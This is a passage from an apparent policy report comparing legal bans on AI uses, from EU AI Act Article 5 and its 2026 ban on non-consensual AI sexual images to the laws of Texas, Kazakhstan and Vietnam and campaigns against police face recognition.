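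The Act prohibits using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence based *solely* on profiling or personality traits. Profiling is the automated analysis of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. A detective may therefore use software to analyse evidence against a suspect, but not to find suspects among people with many debts and a certain kind of car.

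The scope of the ban depends heavily on the word "solely". A police force might argue that its program also uses a few recorded facts, or that an officer adds her own judgement, and the ban does not specify how much either must contribute. The Commission also says the ban does not cover forecasts about places, companies, or administrative offences such as minor regulatory breaches. Programs that send patrols to particular squares on a map therefore remain legal.

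### Faces, emotions and sensitive traits

The Act prohibits using AI to create or expand a face recognition database by untargeted scraping, the mass copying of facial images from the internet or surveillance footage. The ban has no exceptions, but it applies only when all its elements are present. It does not cover searching the web for pictures of one missing girl, because that search is targeted, or copying millions of faces to train a program that draws imaginary people, because that does not produce a face recognition database.

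The ban on inferring emotions applies in workplaces and educational institutions, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or movements, so the ban does not cover a program that judges the mood of an employee's emails. It also does not cover a system that warns sleepy lorry drivers, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The European Commission explains that an employer that infers emotions from faces breaks the law even if the seller's contract forbade that use.

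Outside workplaces and schools, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk. A shop may try to read its customers' emotions from their faces, subject to data protection law, and border guards may use lie detectors like the one the iBorderCtrl project developed. The scientific objection is just as strong at a border as in a workplace. The EU seems to have given more weight to the imbalance of power between employers and employees, though travellers at a border have no more power than employees do.

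The Act bans biometric categorisation systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The list of traits omits age, sex and disability. Software that identifies members of a minority faith by their facial features is forbidden, but a program that looks for headscarves may escape the ban because clothing is not biometric data, even though the police could use it to make the same arrests.

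### Live face recognition by police

The last of the original eight entries, which is also the most detailed, forbids using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement. Real time includes short delays, so that the police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute. The entry does not cover a supermarket that scans its customers for its own purposes, though data protection law does.

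Police may still use the technology where it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify someone suspected of an offence on a list annexed to the Act, if the maximum sentence for it in that country is at least four years.

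The annexed list includes murder, rape, terrorism, drug trafficking and armed robbery. Shoplifting and ordinary burglary are not on it.

An exception does not by itself authorise anything. A police force has to go through these steps:

1. Its country must first pass a law that allows such use and sets detailed rules. A country may allow only some of the exceptions, or none.
2. The force assesses the effects on fundamental rights and registers the system in an EU database. In an urgent case it may register later.
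3. It sends a reasoned request to a judge, or to an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. That authority may agree only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate, with limits on time, place and people.
4. In a justified emergency, the force may start without permission but must ask for it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, it must stop at once and delete all the data and results.
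5. It notifies the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and the data protection authority of each use.

The police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based on a match alone. National authorities report on these uses to the Commission every year.

London's practice would not fit these rules. The Metropolitan Police uses watchlists of 10,000 or more names at crime hotspots, under a policy that it wrote itself. In an EU country, each use would need outside permission, and the force would have to remove everyone wanted for a lesser offence from its watchlists. Glukhin's solo protest would fall far short of qualifying. Even within the EU, Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from parts of EU law on policing, and the European Commission notes that they may decide not to apply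 some of the police-related bans.

### The new ban on AI-made sexual images

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the digital omnibus on AI, mostly simplifies or postpones parts of the AI Act, but also adds two prohibitions to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, except where national law recognises a right to do so, for instance in a criminal investigation. The other covers realistic images, videos or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting that person in sexually explicit activities, without their "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

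The bans apply differently to providers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them. A provider breaks the law if the system is intended to make the forbidden material, as a nudify website is, or if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. A general image generator therefore stays legal if its provider trains it to refuse such requests, filters the results, and corrects the failures that people report. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material, so producing it by accident is not a violation.

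The European Union's ban on non-consensual images does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or pictures that show no intimate parts, such as those from an app for trying on clothes. Brightening an existing nude photograph does not count as "manipulation", but making it more revealing does. These limits address the objection that a ban would cover satire or art.

It is less certain that the ban covers private users. The Act exempts individuals engaged in purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties of deployers, although *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) states that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. The Commission's 2025 guidelines add that a criminal activity is never purely personal. A schoolboy who undresses a classmate's photograph therefore probably breaks Article 5 only if his country's criminal law forbids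 what he did. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise making such images and then publishing them, but it does not settle the case of a boy who keeps the picture to himself.

The Commission has drafted guidelines for the two new bans and is consulting on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). As in 2025, companies had to comply before the Commission issued its official guidance.

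### Fines and enforcement

A provider or deployer that breaks any of the bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a nudify site that takes in €1 million a year could be fined no more than €70,000. The power to take such a site off the market is probably a greater threat to it than the fine.

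Public bodies may face no fine. Each member state decides whether its authorities can fine a ministry or a police force, as the European Commission notes. This especially weakens the ban on live face recognition, which is aimed at the police. A court could still declare a use unlawful, and some violations would show up in the annual reports.

Enforcement is mainly national. Each country designates market surveillance authorities, the kind of regulator that also removes unsafe toys from shops, while the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the bans in EU institutions. The penalty rules took effect in August 2025, six months after the original bans. Countries also had to designate their authorities by then, but some were late. When the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, it gave these delays as one of its reasons.

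Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain to an authority, whether or not the violation affected them. An organisation can therefore complain about a scoring program even if the people scored do not know about it.

The omnibus gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Grok, which is built into X, is an example. The office can inspect premises and demand access to a system. It can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. It must also publish its decisions and name the companies concerned.

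The first official action on nudify apps after the new ban took effect came under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Stanciuc reports that the Commission used it on 2 December to request information from Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta about how such apps reached their users and what the companies had done about it. A request for information is a much weaker measure than a fine, and the three companies distribute or advertise the apps but do not make them. Still, removing an app from two app stores may reduce its use faster than a case against an anonymous developer abroad.

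Other laws already covered some of the listed practices. In September 2024, before any of the bans applied, the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a face database from pictures on the internet. Italy, Greece and France had each fined it €20 million in 2022. The company has no office in the EU and disputed the authorities' jurisdiction. Article 5 makes the practice more clearly illegal, but fines are no easier to collect from a foreign company.

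### Armies, intelligence services and exports

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation is involved. In one of the European Commission's examples, the Act does not cover live face recognition that a private firm runs for an intelligence agency. The Act does apply if the police use the same cameras to look for a thief. A company that sells one product for both exempt and non-exempt purposes must comply with the Act.

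The word "exclusively" and the case law of the Court of Justice limit the exclusion. The court describes national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population, such as terrorism, and has held that road safety does not qualify. Governments also cannot avoid EU law just by declaring that a measure serves national security. But secret services rarely disclose which systems they use, and a court can correct a misuse of the exclusion only if somebody discovers it.

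Human rights treaties contain no equivalent exclusion for military and national security uses. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights applies to intelligence services as well as the police, and it continues to apply in war. The difference is largest for autonomous weapons, which Article 5 does not cover.

Another gap in the Act concerns exports. The amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, applies to providers that supply systems "in the Union", wherever they are based. A company in Singapore that offers German schools a program for reading pupils' emotions is therefore breaking the law, but on a plain reading the ban does not apply to a company in Lisbon that sells the same program only to schools in Singapore, because it is not placing the program on the EU market. The Act also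 exempts research and development until a company supplies the system or tests it in real-world conditions.

This freedom has limits. If the Lisbon company ran the program itself for the foreign schools, it might count as a deployer established in the EU and so fall under the Act. The Act also applies where someone uses a system's output in the EU, and separate export controls cover some surveillance technology. Even so, EU companies may supply tools for practices the EU considers contrary to human dignity, as long as the people affected live elsewhere.

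### Article 5 beside the Council's call

The comparison below assumes that resolution 63/15 repeats the General Assembly's demand that states refrain from or cease using unlawful AI, because this is the more probable reading.

| | Article 5 of the AI Act | The Council's call |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A closed list of ten practices | An open standard for any AI application that cannot comply with human rights law |
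| Legal force | Binding throughout the EU, with Danish and Irish opt-outs from some police rules | Not binding, though it rests on treaties that bind the states that have ratified them |
| Who must act | Providers and deployers, public or private | Mainly states |
| Acts covered | Supply and use, but only use for live police face recognition | Probably use |
| Exceptions | Written into the entries | None listed; states argue proportionality each time |
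| Armies and intelligence services | Excluded | No reported exclusion |
| Penalty | Up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover | None |
| How it adapts | The EU must pass new legislation | Governments and courts apply it to each new system |

Facial recognition searches of recorded footage are the clearest example of a practice that Article 5 permits but the call could cover. Police might film a demonstration and compare every face with a database days later. Protesters have as much to fear from this as from live scanning, and the European Court of Human Rights made no exception for recorded material in Glukhin's case, where the police apparently began with pictures from the internet. The AI Act classifies such searches as high-risk. They must be linked to a crime or a missing person, and in most cases the police must request authorisation within 48 hours. But the omnibus postponed these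 conditions to December 2027, and a force whose software was on the market before then may have until August 2030 if the design does not change significantly. Until the conditions apply, data protection law is the main safeguard.

Article 5 also permits crime maps, lie detectors at borders and many welfare scores, but the way agencies run some of them would be unlawful under a strict application of human rights law.

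Article 5 also forbids some practices that might pass a compliance standard, though these are harder to find. An employee who has trouble reading her own tone might freely ask her company for a program that tells her when she sounds angry. If only she sees the results, it is difficult to name a right that the program violates, yet the ban on inferring emotions at work has no exception for consent. A short search with live face recognition for a burglar wanted on a court warrant could be lawful under the four-part test, and British judges would probably accept it, but it is illegal in the EU because burglary is not on the annexed list. A database of scraped faces might help to identify the dead after a disaster. A government could argue that this use is proportionate, but Article 5 makes no exception for proportionate uses of such databases.

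The EU accepted that a clear rule would forbid a few harmless uses, because employers would otherwise claim that every worker had consented and police forces would claim that every search was urgent.

### Whether a list or a standard works better

A list of prohibited practices lets people know what is banned before they act. A company considering emotion recognition for schools can read Article 5 and drop the idea, whereas under the Council's standard it would have to predict how a court would weigh privacy against the benefit it expected. This certainty also makes punishment fairer, because a regulator can hardly fine a company €35 million for failing a test that lawyers apply in different ways.

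Lists also take less work to apply. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that a rule takes more work to write than a standard, because the legislator has to decide the answer in advance, but less work each time somebody uses it. Suppose 400 police forces are considering the same kind of crime prediction. With a rule, parliament examines the question once, whereas a standard requires each force to carry out its own assessment, and some will reach the answer that suits them. A standard makes more sense for a system that only one agency will build, since a special law for it would be wasted effort.

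However, Article 5 leaves room for interpretation, because its entries contain terms that require judgment, such as "significant harm", "disproportionate" and "reasonable and adequate". The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells companies in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The academic study *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) distinguishes absolute from relative prohibitions within the article and finds that its restrictive scope is limited. The ban on scraping facial images comes closest to a rule that anyone can apply without detailed assessment, while the ban on harmful manipulation is nearly as open to interpretation as the Council's call.

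Precise wording can make a ban easier to evade. A police force can avoid the ban on real-time identification by waiting until the next day to search its footage, or add a fact to a profile so that a prediction no longer rests "solely" on profiling. A general standard is harder to evade because a court can consider a system's effect on people, whatever the system is called.

The strongest evidence for standards is that the AI Act's original eight bans left out nudify apps, which existed well before the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The Commission's omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not include them either, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. EU governments added a ban on them to their negotiating position in March 2026, after the Grok scandal, and the European Parliament did much the same. Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57. The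 ban took effect about eleven months after Grok's users had begun to digitally undress women on a large scale, while an open standard would have covered the practice from the first day.

Privacy and data protection law already applied to sexual deepfakes. Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thought existing laws, above all the Digital Services Act, already went some way towards securing compliance. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who steered the omnibus through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that people saw a gap in the law. McNamara had the better argument, at least about standalone apps. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission act against a platform such as X, but Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that it may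 not cover a separate nudify app. General privacy law had also not stopped such apps from accepting credit card payments.

The general law formally covered the practice but gave regulators no simple case to bring. The new entry in the Act's list gives them one, but it has applied for only a few days, so it is too early to tell whether they will use it. A standard depends on active regulators even more than a list does, and the Council's call does not specify any regulators.

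EU law combines a list of banned practices with case-by-case examination. Article 5 does not affect other prohibitions in EU law, and the European Commission stresses that a system outside the list may still be unlawful, for example because it discriminates or has no legal basis for processing personal data. The whole Act is also subject to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has its own proportionality test. A government that wanted to follow the Council could likewise ban by name the recurring practices that clearly violate human rights and require an examination of everything else.

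An avoidable weakness of the EU's prohibitions is that only new legislation can add to them. The Commission must keep Article 5 under review but cannot extend it by itself, as it can the list of high-risk uses. A ban with fines this large should have a parliament's approval, but a temporary suspension would not need the same approval. If regulators could suspend a new kind of system for six months while Parliament considered a permanent ban, the EU could have acted against nudify apps within weeks of the scandal.

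## AI bans in other laws and treaties

Between January and March 2026, lists of forbidden AI uses took effect in Texas, Kazakhstan and Vietnam. All three borrow from the EU's list but leave out much of it. A European treaty and a UNESCO recommendation also address bans, but neither requires governments to ban any use of AI.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, whose members include the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. In September 2024 it opened for signature its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 4 requires parties to ensure that AI activities are consistent with their human rights obligations. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban", or for other suitable steps, for certain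 uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

This duty begins only when a government itself concludes that a use is incompatible. If a country's police scan faces at demonstrations, for example, Article 16 requires the interior ministry to consider a ban only if the ministry concludes that the scanning violates human rights. Even then, it could decide to write stricter rules for its officers instead. The General Assembly's call to "refrain from or cease the use" of such systems goes further, but it is not binding.

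The convention has a wide exemption for national security. A party need not apply it to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", whereas the EU's AI Act excludes only systems used exclusively for such purposes. A face database that the police share with the secret service might therefore fall outside the convention but not the Act. The exemption comes with the understanding that security activities will respect international human rights law, which already binds those states. The convention does not cover national defence, so it does not apply to autonomous weapons.

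Parties must also address the risks from private companies, but they may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely mainly on the AI Act, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The convention is therefore unlikely to add any bans within the EU.

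The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. Albania had become the 21st signatory in June (Council of Europe, 2026), and the other signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, but only the EU had ratified. The convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. If four more signatories, including at least three member states, ratified in December 2026, the convention would take effect in April 2027.

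Most of the governments that sponsored resolution 63/15 cannot yet join the convention. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the other states that helped to negotiate it may sign. Austria and Greece take part through the EU. Bangladesh, Egypt and the other four sponsors would have to wait until the convention is in force and then be invited, which requires every party's consent.

### UNESCO's two entries

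UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) rejects two uses of AI by name, social scoring and mass surveillance. In the same paragraph, on proportionality, it states that any AI method should rest on "rigorous scientific foundations", a test most emotion recognition would fail. It later states that, as a rule, people should not leave life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

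The recommendation has much wider support than the convention, but member states apply it "on a voluntary basis". IPS News pointed out that UNESCO's 193 members include countries known to use AI for this kind of surveillance. They could accept the wording because it did not require them to change anything.

### Texas

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has applied since 1 January 2026. Some of its bans apply to everyone. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to incite self-harm, violence or crime. Nobody may develop or distribute a system with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes, and nobody may intentionally offer a chatbot that describes sexual conduct while posing as a child. Texas had a ban on tools built to make sexual deepfakes eleven months before the EU did.

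Two other bans apply only to state and local government. Public bodies may not use social scoring if it leads to unjustified treatment, to worse treatment in an unrelated context or to a violation of a legal right. They also may not use AI to identify a particular person from biometric data, or from images gathered from public sources, without consent. This second ban applies only if the gathering would infringe that person's rights. The definition of biometric data excludes photographs, videos and any data generated from them. This seems to exempt the most common form of police face recognition, in which officers compare camera footage with a database.

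One clause that looks much like the Council's call forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI "with the sole intent" of infringing rights guaranteed by the US Constitution. The clause will rarely apply, because even a police force that violates people's rights usually also wants to catch criminals. The ban on discrimination also requires intent, and unequal results are not enough to prove it. Under human rights law, which is stricter, a welfare score that treats foreigners worse for no good reason violates their rights even if nobody meant it to.

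Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so people harmed by a system cannot sue under it. The attorney general must give an offender 60 days to correct a violation. After that, a court can impose penalties of $10,000 to $12,000 for a correctable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be corrected, and up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. The bans on government are probably the hardest to enforce, because the attorney general normally defends state agencies in court.

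The act may also not last in its present form. When Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025, he attached a note saying that if federal law stops states from enforcing their own AI rules, he will instruct agencies to do what is necessary to protect Texas's federal funding.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's list is closer to the EU's. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prohibits creating or operating systems with any of seven "functional capabilities". Five resemble entries in the AI Act: harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, discriminatory classification by biometric data, and determining people's emotions without their consent. The other two are processing personal data illegally and producing content that other laws prohibit. Mammadov (2026) reported in *Kazakhstan adopts its first AI law* that the law took effect in January 2026.

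Kazakhstan's bans apply to both public bodies and companies, and in some respects they go further than the EU's. The ban on reading emotions also covers shops and border posts, although the practice is lawful if the person consents. The law forbids creating such systems on Kazakh territory, so a company there could not build one for export, which EU law seems to allow.

However, a ban on capabilities instead of practices can be too broad. Many general chatbots can guess from a message that the writer is upset. Read literally, the law might forbid these chatbots unless users consent, even if nobody uses them to assess anyone's emotions. Regulators will presumably consider what a system is for.

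Kazakhstan bans social scoring and reading emotions without consent except "in cases provided for by the laws", so parliament can authorise either with an ordinary statute, including for the state's own programs. The list of bans does not mention face recognition by the police. The law leaves penalties to other legislation.

### Vietnam

Vietnam's parliament considered a broader ban than the one it passed. The government's draft of November 2025 had a category of "unacceptable-risk" systems, which included technologies that may cause serious, irreparable harm to human rights or national security. Hanoi Times' *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks* reported that nobody would have been allowed to develop, supply or use these systems in any form. This was an open-ended standard, similar to the Council's call. The law parliament adopted three weeks later has only high-, medium-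 and low-risk categories, and puts its bans in a separate list of prohibited acts.

*Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an English translation of the final text by VGP, the government's news portal. The law took effect on 1 March 2026 and applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals, but not to AI used solely for defence, security or encryption. It forbids imitating real people or events to deceive or manipulate people intentionally and systematically, if this causes serious harm. It also forbids exploiting vulnerable groups, including ethnic minorities, and disabling the mechanisms people use to supervise an AI system. The list of prohibitions does not include social scoring, emotion recognition or face recognition.

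A longer list of AI bans does not necessarily protect human rights better. One entry, which protects the state as much as its citizens, bans using AI to create or spread falsified content that could seriously harm national security or public order. A government could use this ban against someone whose faked video starts a riot, but also against a satirist whose AI-made clip embarrasses a minister. Kazakhstan's ban on illegal content carries a similar risk, because what counts as illegal depends on what the country's other laws allow people to say.

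Violators in Vietnam face administrative sanctions or prosecution, and the law leaves the details of the sanctions to the government. The authorities can also order the temporary suspension or recall of a system after a serious incident, including one that significantly harms human rights. Systems already in operation when the law took effect have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance.

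### Brazil's bill and South Korea's law

The Brazilian Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would ban a list of "excessive risk" AI systems, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Senate's text goes further than the three laws above. It would ban systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime from personality traits or past behaviour, and it omits the word "solely", which weakens the EU's version. It would also ban autonomous weapons, social scoring by public authorities, and live face recognition in public spaces, with many exceptions for the police. Fines could reach 2 per cent of a company's turnover, up to 50 million reais per violation.

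South Korea regulates AI without a list of banned applications. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to label AI-generated content and to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in hiring and lending. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The government's reasons are mainly economic. It wants the country to become one of the world's top three in AI and has promised to keep regulation to a minimum. Yet South Korea helped lead the Council's 2023 resolution, which described some AI applications as an unacceptable risk.

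A government can outlaw an AI practice through criminal or privacy law without putting it on a list of banned AI uses, so counting such lists underestimates how much AI use is illegal. In 2024, for example, South Korea's parliament made it a crime even to possess or watch sexual deepfakes, which is stricter than the EU's ban on the tools that make them.

### Where the lists overlap

The table compares the EU's list with the three laws and the Brazilian Senate's bill.

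| Practice | EU | Texas | Kazakhstan | Vietnam | Brazil (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | If meant to incite self-harm, violence or crime | Yes | If it imitates real people or events | Yes |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social scoring | Yes | By government | Yes, unless a law allows it | No | By government |
| Sexual images of children | Yes | Tools made only for this | If other laws forbid it | If other laws forbid it | Yes |
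| Inferring sensitive traits from biometric data | Yes | No | If used to discriminate | No | No |
| Reading emotions | At work and in education | No | Without consent, unless a law allows it | No | No |
| Live face recognition by police | With exceptions | Only in narrow cases | No | No | With exceptions |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | If based solely on profiling or personality | No | No | No | Yes |
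| Autonomous weapons | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The bans that recur cover manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and sexual images of children, which were already illegal in most countries. The definitions of these practices overlap only in extreme cases. If someone built a chatbot to impersonate a teenager's friend and drive him to suicide, it would probably violate all five texts. If a chatbot used flattery to talk an old man out of his savings, it could be illegal in the EU and Kazakhstan, but Texas's ban on manipulation would apply only if the chatbot incited him to commit a crime or harm someone.

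The bans these laws share mostly leave out police surveillance. None of the three non-EU laws plainly forbids live face recognition or predictive policing, and none turns UNESCO's statement on mass surveillance into a legal rule.

Much of the overlap comes from copying. An earlier version of the Texas bill, in the Texas Legislature's records, repeated more than 20 consecutive words of the AI Act's ban on social scoring, including "natural persons or groups of persons over a certain period of time". Kazakhstan's provision on scoring closely follows the same sentence. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* finds that Vietnam's drafters took many of the concepts from the EU.

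Legislatures that copied the EU's list may still have agreed with it, since none had to adopt its wording. But they also chose what to leave out, which was mostly limits on the police. Kazakhstan copied the ban on social scoring but added an exception for its own statutes, while Texas banned social scoring by government but not by companies. In international law, a shared practice becomes binding custom only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it, and there is little sign that these bans were adopted for that reason.

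The convention's negotiators had a good opportunity to agree on a list of banned practices. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) records that the European Commission took part for the EU, and the Commission's proposal for the AI Act had been public since 2021. The negotiators instead agreed on a duty to assess the need for bans, without naming any practice. Governments broadly agree that some uses of AI are unacceptable, and many would include social scoring, but they have not agreed on a common set of bans.

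## What civil-society groups want banned, and the replies

Campaign groups began naming the AI practices they want banned before governments did. The coalition Stop Killer Robots launched its campaign against autonomous weapons in 2013, and the largest campaigns against face recognition date from early 2021. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls Michelle Bachelet's September 2021 report a foundational resource for organisations that want red lines. Bachelet's report gave them an official source for the word "ban", but their main demands were older and went further.

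### Face recognition in public places

On 7 June 2021 six organisations published an open letter calling for a worldwide ban on biometric surveillance. Access Now coordinated the letter, and the other five were Amnesty International, European Digital Rights (EDRi), Human Rights Watch, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the Brazilian consumer institute IDEC. More than 200 organisations and experts signed it that year, according to Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*.

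Statewatch's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021) asks legislators to prohibit software that recognises people by their face, gait or voice wherever it enables mass surveillance of publicly accessible spaces, or surveillance there that singles out minorities and dissidents. The ban would cover police, intelligence agencies and border guards, as well as shops, stadiums and landlords. Governments would stop buying such systems, prosecutors could not use the results as evidence, and companies would stop developing and selling the technology for these purposes. The letter is mainly about systems that compare one face with many. A phone that checks its owner's face against a single stored picture would fall outside the ban, unless the maker collects the pictures in a central database that others could reuse.

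The signatories rejected a moratorium because they thought further study would only confirm that the practice is incompatible with human rights. "No technical or legal safeguards could ever fully eliminate the threat", they wrote, and greater accuracy would only make the software better at surveillance. Human rights law sets a lower bar, since the proportionality test requires only that the remaining harm be justified. A search warrant does not eliminate the threat of abuse either. Their argument about oversight is stronger. Once a city has the cameras, a government can turn them on protesters overnight by changing the watchlist, and a court may not hear of it for years. Three months after the letter, Bachelet called only for a moratorium.

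In Europe, the Reclaim Your Face coalition sought a ban on biometric mass surveillance through a European citizens' initiative, which obliges the European Commission to respond if a million people sign. The initiative closed with 78,092 signatures, less than 8 per cent of what it needed, according to the coalition's *How do we make a change?*. The campaign did much better with politicians. In October 2021 the European Parliament voted by 377 to 248 for a non-binding report that called for a ban, which the coalition's *Our voices have been heard* called a huge victory. According to the coalition, Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, later met the campaigners and promised to propose a wider ban.

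Amnesty International began its own campaign, Ban the Scan, in New York in January 2021. Amnesty International (2021) demanded a total ban on the use, development, production, sale and export of face recognition for mass surveillance by the police and other government agencies. Its main example was Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser whom the police accused of assaulting an officer by shouting into a megaphone. Dozens of officers came to his flat in August 2020, one holding a face recognition report that matched him to an Instagram photograph. By the end of 2023 Amnesty had widened its demand to cover identification by private companies too, according to Amnesty International's *EU*.

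The New York campaign now has 27 member organisations. Four bills in the state legislature would ban face recognition by the police, landlords, schools and businesses open to the public, and two in the city council would cover such businesses, residential buildings and the city government, according to Ban the Scan's *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*. In November 2026 Mayor Zohran Mamdani endorsed the city bill on businesses, according to S.T.O.P., a local anti-surveillance group. He was reacting to the use of face recognition at Madison Square Garden, an arena that has turned lawyers away. Amnesty started the campaign because of the police, but Mamdani's endorsement concerns private venues.

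Other American cities, including San Francisco, Boston, Portland and Minneapolis, banned police use of facial recognition years ago. New Orleans passed a ban in 2020 but relaxed it in 2022, after violent crime rose. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had got around their bans by asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. The 2021 letter addressed part of this problem by calling on legislators to stop police using results from private companies, but a city has no authority over police in neighbouring jurisdictions.

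### What the police and some scholars answer

Police forces defend face recognition mostly by citing people they have found with it. In January 2025 a Metropolitan Police camera in south London identified a registered sex offender who was walking with a six-year-old girl, in breach of a court order. A judge later jailed him for two years. The 2021 letter claims that law enforcement agencies already have enough people and technology to keep the public safe without face recognition. That is a poor answer to this case, because no officer was looking for the man that day and he would probably have walked past unnoticed.

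Some statistical evidence also supports the police's case. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024) compared 268 American cities between 1997 and 2020 and found that homicide and other serious violence fell more where the police had adopted face recognition. The cause is uncertain because cities that buy new technology often change other things at the same time. American police also mostly search recorded pictures of suspects, so the study provides little evidence about scanning crowds. Arrest totals from live scanning are of limited use because they do not show how many of those arrested the police would have missed without it.

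Nottinghamshire Police made a broader claim in July 2026, when it called face recognition "just another tool to fight crime". Eight organisations, including Liberty and Big Brother Watch, wrote to the force in August and asked it to stop using the technology at once. Collings (2026), in *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police*, replies that the cameras take a biometric print of everyone who walks past and so treat everyone as a suspect by default. The campaigners are right that the comparison with other tools is misleading, since a police radio, for example, collects nothing from passers-by. But many countries accept roadside alcohol checks at which police stop every driver, so the fact that the cameras scan everyone doesn't by itself show that the police should stop using them.

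Finding missing people is the most sympathetic reason for using the technology. In April 2018 the Delhi police compared photographs of about 45,000 children in care homes with records of missing children, and the Indian government reported 2,930 matches within four days. In 2019 the government told the Delhi High Court that the software could not distinguish boys from girls. Whatever the true number of matches, this kind of search doesn't need cameras in the street. A ban limited to public surveillance, the main demand of the 2021 letter, could leave it legal. Amnesty's wider demand to end face recognition for identification would be much harder to reconcile with it.

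Some legal scholars want strict conditions instead of a ban. In *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), Clare Garvie, Alvaro Bedoya and Jonathan Frankle of Georgetown University proposed that American police scan crowds only in emergencies and with a court order. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2021) would prohibit general scanning but let the police identify a particular suspect with a warrant that met a higher standard than usual. Both proposals resemble the exceptions in the AI Act. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who later signed the open letter, argued in 2018 that such conditions fail over time because they make the technology acceptable, the police and the public come to depend on it, and legislators then loosen the conditions.

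London's experience partly supports Hartzog and Selinger, since the police there went from a few trials to permanent cameras in about ten years. But the police wrote their own rules, so this does not show how a strict statute with an outside judge would work.

British campaigners now seek both a ban and legal safeguards. In June 2026, two months before the letter to Nottinghamshire, digital rights groups sent the Home Office a list of "minimum, necessary" protections for its planned law on police face recognition, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports. This is sensible if they expect to lose the argument for a ban, but a minister can quote the list as evidence that even the critics think the practice can be lawful.

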